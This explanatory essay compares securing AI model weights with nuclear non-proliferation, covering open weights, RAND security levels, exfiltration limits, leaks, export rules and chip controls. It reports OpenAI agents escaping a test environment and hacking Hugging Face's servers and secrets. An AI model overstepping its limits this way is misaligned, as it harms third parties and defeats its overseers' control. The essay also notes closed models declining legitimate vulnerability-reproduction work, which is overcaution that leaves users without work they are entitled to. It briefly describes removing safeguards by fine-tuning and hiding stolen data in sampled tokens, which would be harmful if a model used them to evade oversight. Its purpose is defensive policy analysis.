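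When Moonshot announced its open-weight model K3.1 Pro in October, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it a score of 55 on its index, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). No open-weight model had come so close to the best closed ones on that index, though the gap is wider on some other tests.

Developers have good reasons for these releases. A company that holds the weights can run the model on its own computers without sending confidential data to anyone else. It can adapt the model to its own work, and no supplier can withdraw it. Mistral also argues that open weights help with security work, because defending software often starts with proving that a flaw is real, and closed models may refuse to help with that. On one test, in which a model must reproduce a known flaw and then fix it, Mistral Large 4 scored 82 per cent, while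 Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they declined the task.

NTIA weighed such benefits against the risks in 2024 and concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but it left open the possibility of imposing them later. It recommended monitoring for new risks, but recognized that evidence of a danger might arrive only after a model with the dangerous ability was public. A nuclear regulator who learns that a reactor design is unsafe can order the reactors to shut down, but open weights can't be reliably recalled, so their dangers need to be found before release.

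Mistral first offered Large 4 as an online preview for about three weeks, during which security companies and government authorities tested a version with fewer restrictions. Mistral kept training the model during those weeks, and its score on Terminal-Bench rose by 13 percentage points, so at least some of the testers' early findings must have concerned a weaker model than the one the public received.

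Leaks still matter even though open release is popular and companies give away trillion-parameter models, because a thief may obtain a version the developer would not choose to publish. That version may be stronger than any model the developer would release, or may date from before the developer removed dangerous abilities.

### Safeguards that the holder can remove

Most models come with safeguards, chiefly training that makes them refuse harmful requests. Anyone who holds the weights can remove these safeguards with a modest amount of further training. The refusal rates that developers publish do not measure how a model behaves after that. Mistral found that Large 4 refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious hacking requests, the highest rate it measured among open models, but this figure is for the model as Mistral released it.

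Researchers have tried to train models whose safeguards survive tampering. Some methods make removal slower or harder, which may deter casual users. As far as is publicly known, none reliably stops a skilled, persistent person with full access to the weights from removing the safeguards.

A developer can also try to leave the dangerous skill out. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of K3.1 Pro. It then compared models on its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

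| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 per cent |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81 per cent |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7 per cent |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5 per cent |

In principle this is more robust than teaching a model to refuse, because someone with the weights can't unlock knowledge the model doesn't have. In this case it achieved fairly little. The released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor, probably because exploiting a flaw depends largely on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Cutting data may work better for a subject such as dangerous biology, where more of the relevant knowledge is specialised.

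The third row shows another difficulty. A user who wanted the skills that Moonshot had cut could download DeepSeek's model instead. One developer's restraint does little if another has already released a model with the same ability, much as a careful exporter could not stop A. Q. Khan's customers from buying elsewhere.

### How weights age

A nuclear warhead needs maintenance because its explosives and some other components deteriorate, but its uranium lasts indefinitely for practical purposes. A weight file also lasts as long as someone keeps a readable copy, though it loses value as better models appear.

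Amazon's tests give an idea of how fast this happens. One set, AI SWE, contains software tasks that Amazon took from its own businesses and kept out of Ergo's training. Another, Ultra Long Horizon, is harder than AI SWE for every model in the table below.

| Model | Status in December 2026 | AI SWE | Ultra Long Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed, current generation | 85.3 | 60.1 |
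| GPT-6 Astra | Closed, current generation | 80.8 | 44.9 |
| Ergo | Open-weight | 65.4 | 20.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open-weight | 58.6 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed, previous generation | 55.3 | 7.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed, previous generation | 40.8 | 5.7 |

If a thief had stolen Claude Opus 4.8 while it was Anthropic's current Opus model, by December 2026 the thief could have legally downloaded, for free, two models that beat it on both tests. Amazon chose these tests and has a product to promote, and K3.1 Pro beats Ergo on most of the public coding tests that Amazon reports. But the two open-weight models still outperform the older closed ones.

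Because models become outdated, their weights need to stay secret only for a limited time. Highly enriched uranium, by contrast, needs guarding for as long as it exists, since a kilogram stolen in 1992 would be just as useful today. A developer that protects a model until freely available models match it has prevented most of the harm a leak could have done. This is more achievable than permanent secrecy, and it means an old leak is less concerning than a new one.

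A new model still needs strong protection. A thief who steals it in the first month gets it when it is most valuable, because few others have anything like it and defenders have had no time to prepare.

An old model also does not become harmless when a better one appears, because its abilities stay the same. The Hiroshima bomb is primitive by modern standards, but it would still destroy a city centre. The danger from an old model depends on how much defences have improved since its release. Defences against hacking may well have improved, since defenders can use newer models to find and fix the flaws that an old model could exploit, provided that people install the fixes. Protection against a new disease takes much longer to develop and distribute, so an old model that could help someone create such a disease would stay dangerous for longer.

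A holder can also improve old weights. Kimi's announcement describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more computing power spent on the later stages of training. Anyone could download K3 in July 2026, when it solved a third of the tasks on Moonshot's hacking test. By October, further training had raised that to 81 per cent, even with the cuts. Moonshot had the chips and staff to do this. Many thieves would not, but a government might. An assessment of a leaked model should therefore consider both what the model could do when it leaked and what its new holder could turn it into.

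## Protecting weights when secrecy has no second barrier

Stolen weights are much closer to a usable product than a stolen bomb design is, so secrecy has to provide most of the protection for weights that the shortage of fissile material provides against bombs. The weights also have to stay secret while large numbers of chips read them all day to answer customers.

How hard it is to protect model weights depends on who wants to steal them. The most detailed public study is *Securing AI Model Weights* by RAND (2024), an American research organisation. It is based largely on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff from frontier AI companies and government specialists in information security.

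### Five levels of attacker and defence

RAND sorts attackers by their resources and skill, and defines a security level (SL) to match each group.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, monitoring of copies | Not specified |
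| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Central storage, software that makes copying hard | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights in use | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network | 8 |

The last two rows differ mainly in how badly a state wants the weights. According to RAND, the leading agencies can run SL4-type operations more than 100 times a year, but they reserve their greatest efforts for a few targets.

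RAND lists 38 routes to the weights, in nine groups. Many are familiar, such as unpatched software and stolen passwords, but an attacker might also bribe or blackmail an employee, get an accomplice hired, compromise a supplier or break into the building. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these routes against real targets. RAND's experts thought eight of them were probably beyond criminals and insiders but feasible for states.

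The number of routes to the weights matters because a thief needs only one that works. A developer that guards its main copy perfectly gains little if a less protected copy exists elsewhere. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task because every route to a bomb requires fissile material.

RAND addresses this problem with the layers in the last column. If k layers fail independently, each with an illustrative 30 per cent chance of failing against some attacker, the chance that all fail is 0.3^k. That is 9 per cent for two layers, 0.8 per cent for four and less than 0.01 per cent for eight.

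Extra layers of security can in principle replace the missing second barrier, but they are hard to keep independent because one company builds and runs them all. An administrator with broad privileges, or a flaw in a shared component, could defeat many of them at once. The shortage of fissile material is a more reliable barrier because it does not depend on the people who failed to keep the weapon design secret.

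RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. Some experts thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Given such sharp disagreement, SL4 and SL5 are better read as informed judgements than as tested standards.

### What has changed since 2024

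RAND's levels are still the common vocabulary, and later work has mostly built on them. Nevo, who led the RAND study, proposed a national programme to reach the top level in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, partly because AI models will make less well-resourced attackers more capable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project to write a technical standard, with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI laboratories. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026.

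RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same approach to knowledge of how to train models and lists 44 routes of attack. Such knowledge is harder to protect than weights because an employee can pass some of it on in a short conversation.

It is much less clear how well developers protect their weights. They publish few details of their security, which is partly sensible, since details help attackers. In May 2025 Anthropic said that its new protections for Claude Opus 4 aimed to stop most non-state attackers but not the most capable states, which is roughly the aim of SL3. Outsiders can confirm so little that RAND wrote in its follow-up study only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels.

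Developers are probably still some way from reaching SL5. RAND expected some of the necessary changes to take years because they affect how companies build data centres. A developer that began working to the new standard when it appeared would have had about seven months by December 2026.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

The simplest defence is to keep fewer copies. RAND recommends holding all copies on a small number of monitored systems, because a company cannot protect those it has lost track of. Yet according to *Security*, a May 2025 talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, weights sometimes still sat on researchers' laptops.

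The next step is to give fewer people access to the weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a developer cannot secure a model unless it cuts this number to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical. The dispute is partly about productivity, because researchers need to experiment on the models they are improving.

A restricted interface removes much of the conflict. Most employees need to run or adjust a model, and few need to read the weights themselves. The company can give most employees software that does this but will not export the weights. The staff who maintain that software still have to be trustworthy, but there are fewer of them.

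A company can easily encrypt weights in storage or on their way between data centres, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to calculate with them, and an intruder on the machine could copy them then. Confidential computing uses hardware protections that are meant to prevent this. The processor decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read, and it receives the key only after proving that it is running approved software.

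RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, though in mid-2024 the technology was not ready for everyday use. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) still calls such hardware protection promising but notes that not every server has it. The protection also makes the developer depend on the chip's maker, whose mistakes could expose the weights.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

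Most thefts of weights require moving a very large file out of the building, however the thief got in. The outgoing network connection is therefore the closest thing weights have to a chokepoint, although it exists only at the developer's own site.

A company can limit how fast data passes through it. For a file of one terabyte and a limit of one megabyte per second, the transfer time is

t = 10¹² bytes / 10⁶ bytes per second = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 11.6 days.

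The same file would take 2.2 hours over an unrestricted gigabit link. An incomplete copy would probably be little use, so on the restricted link the company has most of the 11.6 days to notice the transfer and cut the connection.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that Anthropic uses limits of this kind. The paper also recommends that a server send a message only in reply to a request, which stops an intruder from pushing data out unprompted. Thiergart and colleagues' standard would build the limit into the physical connection, so that it holds even if the other defences fail.

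However, the limit only slows a theft, and the delay is useless unless someone detects the intruder before the copying is complete. RAND says that most intrusions by the most capable attackers go undiscovered for years. At one megabyte per second, an intruder who went unnoticed for a year could take about 31 terabytes. For a single terabyte to take a year to copy, the company would have to lower the limit to about 32 kilobytes per second.

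A limit of 32 kilobytes per second may be too low for a busy service. At four bytes per token, it allows only about 8,000 tokens of text per second, whereas one megabyte per second allows about 250,000. RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly harmless to customers, while others thought them ineffective and damaging. Compression makes weights somewhat harder to protect, because a smaller file takes less time to steal.

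A network limit also does not stop an employee who walks out with a storage drive or an administrator who can switch the limit off.

A thief who controls a server could also hide stolen data in the answers it has to send to customers. A language model usually chooses at random among several likely next tokens, and the thief could make those choices encode a message. One defence is to recompute some of the answers using the random numbers the server should have used, then look for choices that do not fit.

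*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tested a check of this sort on four models. The check quickly caught attackers who did not know the random numbers. Some who knew them escaped detection for at least 250 responses while sending a few hundredths of a bit per token.

At a leak rate of 0.03 bits per token, for example, stealing a terabyte would take about 270 trillion tokens, far too many for a thief to take a large model from a single server. But a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500 tokens, the length of a long essay, and a thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights would need only the key. Limits on outgoing data therefore protect the weights file much better than they protect small secrets such as encryption keys.

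### Confirmed thefts and allegations

No developer is known to have publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights in 2025 or 2026. The confirmed leaks are older. RAND counted "at least one known case (and arguably two)". These were Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. In both cases the developer had already given copies to outsiders.

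The most worrying confirmed breach of 2026 involved AI agents. In July, O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* that OpenAI had admitted its models broke out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets (usually passwords and access keys).

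In this case, software inside a leading developer reached credentials it should not have had. Larger thefts often begin this way, though no theft of weights was reported. RAND's categories fit the case awkwardly because the intruder was neither an outside hacker nor a disgruntled employee.

Insiders have stolen other AI secrets. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and the software that runs them. He began copying files in 2022, and Google found out in late 2023.

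Other accusations concern distillation, in which one company trains a model on another's outputs. OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of this in January 2025. If the accusation is correct, DeepSeek acquired some of the abilities of OpenAI's models without obtaining their weights.

The lack of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring, because the record would probably look much the same if a state had copied a model or two. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. Victims may also be unaware of some thefts.

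### The American export control on closed weights

For a time, US law treated some weights much as it treats sensitive equipment. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, created a category, ECCN 4E091, for model weights. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, this category covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Exporters would have needed a licence unless an exception applied. The *AI Diffusion Rule*, which contained the category, also applied to some weights produced outside the United States.

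Weights that a developer had published were exempt. This was reasonable, because a licence cannot stop people abroad from getting a file that anyone may download. Oddly, though, it meant that a company needed permission to send a powerful model to one foreign customer but not to publish it.

The control never operated in practice. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the rule was still legally in effect (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against it because the government has five years to bring a case.

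That uncertainty ended on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a new rule formally removed ECCN 4E091 and most of the rest of the 2025 rule. The new rule tightened controls on remote access to advanced chips but did not replace the category for weights.

The government can still act against a particular company. On June 12, 2026, it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The reported reason was a method of bypassing the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government exempted some trusted partners two weeks later and then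 withdrew the order, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported.

The legal basis for the order was doubtful. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had long held that remote use of software is not an export. But the department's power to send such letters is well established. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says that the department has used them fairly regularly for chip exports to China and does not publish them. As of late 2026, no standing American export rule singles out closed weights, but a developer could receive a private order about its own weights.

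The loss of ECCN 4E091 probably matters less for theft than for lawful business, because a thief would ignore an export control anyway. A company that wants to put its weights in a foreign data centre would have to comply with one, and the government could make good security there a condition of the licence.

### The chance of at least one leak

In 1992 an engineer at a nuclear institute in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium. The engineer took small amounts over several months so that each loss would pass as ordinary waste. A data thief might similarly copy files out slowly to stay under a limit on outgoing data. Police recovered the uranium, which was far too little for a bomb.

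Each theft of uranium supplies only the amount stolen, but a single leak of model weights could eventually supply everyone, so preventing the first leak matters most.

Suppose that n developers each hold a dangerous model, and that each has the same chance p of a leak in any year. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak in T years is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(nT).

The inputs below are illustrative, because nobody has good data on p.

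| Yearly chance of a leak at each developer | 5 developers, 5 years | 10 developers, 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 2.5 per cent | 4.9 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 22 per cent | 39 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 40 per cent | 64 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 72 per cent | 92 per cent |

If five developers each have a 2 per cent yearly risk of leaking their model weights, there is a 40 per cent chance of at least one leak within five years, even though each developer would go 50 years between leaks on average. To reduce that chance to 5 per cent, each would need a yearly risk of about 0.2 per cent. A model needs protection only until freely available models match it, but developers keep training new ones, so the risk continues.

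The independence assumption is certainly wrong. Developers buy chips and software from the same suppliers and face the same foreign agencies, so a newly discovered flaw could expose several of them together. In the extreme case, where all five developers leak in the same year or none does, a yearly risk of 2 per cent makes the chance of any leak over five years 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 per cent, instead of 40. Each failure would be worse, however, because it would release five models.

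Dependence can also raise the chance of at least one leak above the formula's figure, because an agency that fails against one developer may turn to another. Even then, the chance cannot exceed the sum of the separate risks, which is 25 × 2 per cent, or 50 per cent. The exact answer depends heavily on how the leaks are related, but low risks at individual companies can still add up to a substantial overall risk.

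The developers will not be equally careful either. Suppose four of them each have a 1 per cent risk of a leak per year and the fifth has a 10 per cent risk. If leaks are independent, the chance of at least one over five years is 52 per cent. Eliminating the risk at the four careful developers would lower that chance only to 41 per cent, while reducing the fifth developer's yearly risk to 1 per cent would lower it to 22 per cent.

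## Training compute as a barrier before a model exists

Until a developer trains a model with a given ability, there are no weights to steal, and anyone who wants that ability has to train a model themselves. Training takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, so a government that controlled the supply of chips could slow or stop a project before it produced any weights. This is the reasoning behind the comparison of chips to uranium.

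### Closer to a centrifuge than to uranium

Sastry and colleagues compare how nuclear material and AI models are produced. Miners dig up uranium ore, mills refine it, and enrichment plants turn it into reactor fuel or bomb material. Chip factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train models, which may be harmless or dangerous. Both processes are slow and expensive and use large installations that outsiders might watch.

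They add that the comparison is inexact, because a chip does the processing and is not the material being processed. A chip is more like a centrifuge, a data centre is more like an enrichment plant, and the trained model is the counterpart of enriched uranium.

Nuclear inspectors can measure enriched uranium as well as watch the plant that makes it, but a data centre produces a file whose copies nobody can count, so control over AI training has to rely almost entirely on the machines. Many states managed to build their own centrifuges, which suggests that controls on machines can fail. Advanced chips are far harder to make, and this is the best reason to expect chip controls to work.

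Chips are also harder to control because, unlike centrifuges, they can be used remotely. A company can rent chips on another continent and train a model on them over the internet without importing anything.

### The four tests applied to chips

Chips score high on all four of Sastry and colleagues' tests, but the scores hide some differences from nuclear material.

Large data centres are easy to detect. They can cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars, and Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 had a power capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. A state might hide one underground or inside another industrial site, though as of early 2024 nobody had shown that this could work for an AI supercomputer. A satellite image of a data centre doesn't reveal what its chips are computing.

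Individual chips are much harder to detect than uranium because they emit no radiation, so in a shipping container they look like any other electronics. Nuclear inspectors also use radiation to identify exactly what a material is. Chip controls therefore depend more on sales records and inspections, and less on catching goods in transit.

Chips are excludable because whoever holds one can disconnect it from the network, and an operator who discovers an intruder can cut off their access. But if the intruder has already copied a file, the operator cannot stop them from using the copy.

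Chips are also easy to count, and their speed is known, so it is possible to estimate how many a training run needs. If a run takes C operations, each chip performs r operations per second at best and achieves a fraction u of that, and the run lasts T seconds, the number of chips is

N = C / (r · u · T).

Sastry and colleagues use an estimate that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ operations. They assume that Nvidia's H100 chip can perform up to 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and achieves 30 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, a training run of 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, would need about 8,700 chips.

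That figure is the closest equivalent for chips of a significant quantity, the IAEA's measure of one bomb's worth of material. It suggests that a chip regime can tolerate more losses than a nuclear one. 8 kg of missing plutonium might be enough for a bomb, but a few hundred missing chips would not have been enough to train GPT-4 in a reasonable time.

On concentration, chips do better than the equipment that nuclear export controls cover. The supply chain narrows to a few companies:

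| Step | Main company | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands) | The only supplier |
| Manufacturing of advanced chips for other companies | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90 per cent in 2020, with Samsung making the rest |
| Design of graphics chips for data centres | Nvidia (United States) | Over 90 per cent in the early 2020s |

By contrast, each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a new competitor can't appear quickly.

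But this concentration may not last, because a Chinese company may one day match ASML or TSMC. Investment can't remove a bomb's need for uranium, which is a matter of physics. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites conflicting assessments of how soon Chinese chipmakers might catch up. One describes Chinese chipmaking as "generations behind" in key areas, while another finds Chinese chips approaching recent Western designs.

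### What American law restricts

The United States began restricting exports of its most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The controls also cover chipmaking equipment, including ASML's most advanced machines. Nuclear suppliers similarly control enrichment equipment as well as uranium.

The policy has since become looser in some ways and tighter in others. BIS had normally refused licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, but in January 2026 its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case review of applications that met certain conditions. A seller could ship no more than half as much of a product to China and Macau as it had shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory had to test the chips, and the buyer had to screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised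 remote use.

Chinese companies' data centres abroad remained under stricter rules. In guidance dated May 31, BIS (2026) told exporters they still needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo, wherever the chips were going.

A Chinese company could still rent chips that belonged to somebody else. On November 16, BIS issued a rule to stop companies getting round the controls through "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries", as quoted in CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access to AI* (2026). Data centres and chip exporters must now check who owns or controls their customers.

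The rule also requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary saw a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get the new licences (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The rule took effect on November 19 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026), so much of it is untested as of early December.

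The government may allow the sale of many H200s to China while trying to stop Chinese companies from renting newer chips in Malaysia. This combination is odd as a non-proliferation policy, but it makes more sense as an attempt to keep China a generation behind while American companies continue to earn money there. Nuclear suppliers also sell reactors to countries they do not fully trust, but they demand safeguards in return, whereas no international inspectorate checks compliance with the January rule.

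### Smuggled chips

Nobody knows how many AI chips smugglers have taken to China. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a study for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand arrived in 2024. Their median estimate was 140,000.

Even the lowest estimate exceeds the 8,700 chips needed for a run the size of GPT-4's, if the smuggled chips were as fast as H100s. The median would be enough for 16 such runs at once. But the chips probably went to many different buyers, and a training run needs them in one place with fast connections between them. The estimates of smuggled chips also differ by a factor of ten or more, whereas the IAEA could state how much uranium Iran had in June 2025 to a tenth of a kilogram.

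In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with illegally sending American servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to Sputnik, a Russian state outlet relaying an NBC report. If each chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, the alleged shipments would amount to about 60,000 chips.

Nvidia's deals with a company called Megaspeed were larger still, at a reported $12 billion. Johnson writes that some of the chips may have gone to China, but nobody has established how many, if any. House Democrats have asked for records on how officials handled the investigation.

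These figures make some earlier judgements look optimistic. The researcher Haydn Belfield reported in 2024 that most assessments considered diversion relatively small and insignificant. Diverted chips may still be a small share of all the chips Nvidia sells, but 140,000 is a significant number if a few thousand are enough for a serious project.

### Checks built into the chip

A centrifuge can't report where it is, but a chip can. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to have a way of checking whether advanced chips have gone astray. One option is a location check based on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. If the reply takes t seconds and c is the speed of light, the chip can be no farther away than

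d = ct / 2.

A chip in Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so it would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server there. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. A smuggler could cheat by extracting a chip's key and giving it to a computer in the approved country, but would have to do so for every chip.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need only a few dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. The Semiconductor Industry Association nevertheless called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia belongs to the association. But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told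 Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Some of the bill's supporters also have an interest in it, since three companies that wrote to Congress in its favour develop location technology.

The bill may be weaker than its purpose suggests. The version that a House committee passed in March, as quoted in Rehman's blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), lets the Commerce Department choose among several kinds of check, including "periodic" audits. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that a smuggler who knows when the auditors are coming can move the chips back in time. Nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for this reason. In November, Congress was still considering whether to put the bill into the annual defence act, with a final text due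 in December.

A location check also does nothing about rented chips, which can sit exactly where they should while someone in another country uses them. To find out what chips are doing, governments would need other tools. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 of them by readiness, including these:

| Tool | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Power monitoring | Heavy, steady electricity use points to a large cluster | Usable now, but can't identify AI training by itself |
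| Location check | The chip answers timed messages | Near-term in software |
| Computation meter | The chip counts its operations and stops at a limit | Needs research and development |
| Proof of training | The developer saves snapshots of the weights, and an inspector repeats parts of the run | Needs research and development |
| Expiring licence | The chip slows down or stops unless an authority renews its permission | Needs research and development |
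| Joint approval | A large run starts only when several parties have signed it | Speculative |

The tools that a treaty would need most are mostly the least ready. For features built into chips, the main problem is time. Chipmakers would need between 18 months and four years to develop them, and the new chips would need about four more years to become common. A programme that started in December 2026 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Space on the chip is a smaller problem. One meter design uses 10,000 security blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each, a total of at most 400 million, or half a per cent of the transistors on an H100.

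Chips without these features would stay in use in the meantime. Chipmakers could add some checks to existing chips through a software update, but a smuggler would have no reason to install it.

A state that owns a chip can take it apart. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the features don't have to survive this, as long as tampering leaves evidence an inspector can find. IAEA seals work on the same principle. A well-equipped laboratory might defeat the protection on one chip, but repeating this on thousands would be very expensive.

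Off-switches in chips raise a political problem that seals do not. The IAEA can report a state but cannot shut down its reactors remotely. If chips needed a licence that a foreign government could refuse to renew, that government would have power over the buyer's AI laboratories and any hospitals and banks that used the same chips. Many states would refuse to buy on those terms, or would look harder for another supplier.

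### What nuclear inspections suggest for a treaty

States impose export controls on a country without its consent. Under a treaty, states would agree to limit training and let others check that they comply. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, asked whether the history of nuclear arms control suggests that such checks are feasible.

Baker reviewed treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, American-Soviet and American-Russian arms limits, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest system in each group had no known major failure. Weaker predecessors failed, most notably the inspections that missed Iraq's secret programme. The record is good, but it rests on only a few known attempts at serious cheating, and undiscovered violations would not appear in it.

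The history is more useful for showing what states will accept. Governments worry that inspectors of AI data centres would see commercial and military secrets. The United States and the Soviet Union had the same worry about missiles, but they told each other where their nuclear bases were. Under a later treaty, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their shape. Baker thinks AI inspections could be about as acceptable to states as nuclear ones if engineers developed ways to check chips without exposing their code and data. By a rough calculation, inspecting large data centres would cost about the same as nuclear inspections or less.

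Baker also recommends starting with an incomplete system that states can expand. Nuclear safeguards began with research reactors and later spread to all of a state's nuclear facilities. Inspectors gained wider powers only after safeguards failed to detect Iraq's weapons program. This path may be harder to follow with AI. The nuclear system took decades to mature, and the amount of uranium needed for a bomb did not shrink much in that time.

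*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed that only countries that regulated advanced AI to an agreed standard, and let an international agency check, could import the best chips. Access to the chips might persuade states to join the agreement, much as the NPT offers peaceful nuclear technology in return for inspections. The offer is attractive only while members control the supply of these chips. Belfield accepted that the plan would lose much of its point if better algorithms or widely distributed training made large concentrations of chips unnecessary.

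### A quantity that keeps shrinking

Better algorithms are already reducing the number of chips that a given ability requires. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a fall of about 65 per cent a year. A later study by some of the same researchers, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), used a different method and found somewhat faster progress.

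If the halving time is h months, the compute needed after t months is

C(t) = C(0) · 2^(−t/h).

If the compute requirement halves every eight months, it halves 4.5 times in three years and falls by a factor of about 23. The 2024 study gave a range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time. The table applies this range to the run that needed 8,700 H100s for 90 days. At the cloud prices Sastry and colleagues used, that run would have cost about $100 million in early 2024.

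| Halving time | Yearly fall | Chips needed three years later | Cost at the same chip prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 81 per cent | About 60 | About $0.7 million |
| 8 months | 65 per cent | About 380 | About $4.4 million |
| 14 months | 45 per cent | About 1,500 | About $17 million |

If chips also became cheaper, with the price of a given amount of computing halving every two years, the middle figure would fall further, from $4.4 million to about $1.6 million. These figures are extrapolations from a trend, and some of the gains may appear only in large training runs. But even at the slowest rate in the table, the cost would fall considerably in the five and a half to eight years it would take to introduce on-chip meters.

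Centrifuges have made uranium enrichment cheaper, but a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes as much separative work today as it did in 1945, and a bomb still needs kilograms of it. A government could therefore set a threshold for uranium decades ago and leave it alone, whereas a threshold for training compute gradually stops covering the models it was meant to cover.

Better algorithms do not lower the compute barrier for someone who wants to match the newest models, because leading developers use those algorithms too and keep buying more chips. Belfield cites a projection that a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4's, with tens of millions of H100s or equivalent chips. Chip controls may therefore keep most countries away from the frontier indefinitely. But they can only delay the spread of any particular ability, and a model that can help someone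 make a dangerous pathogen is still dangerous after newer models surpass it.

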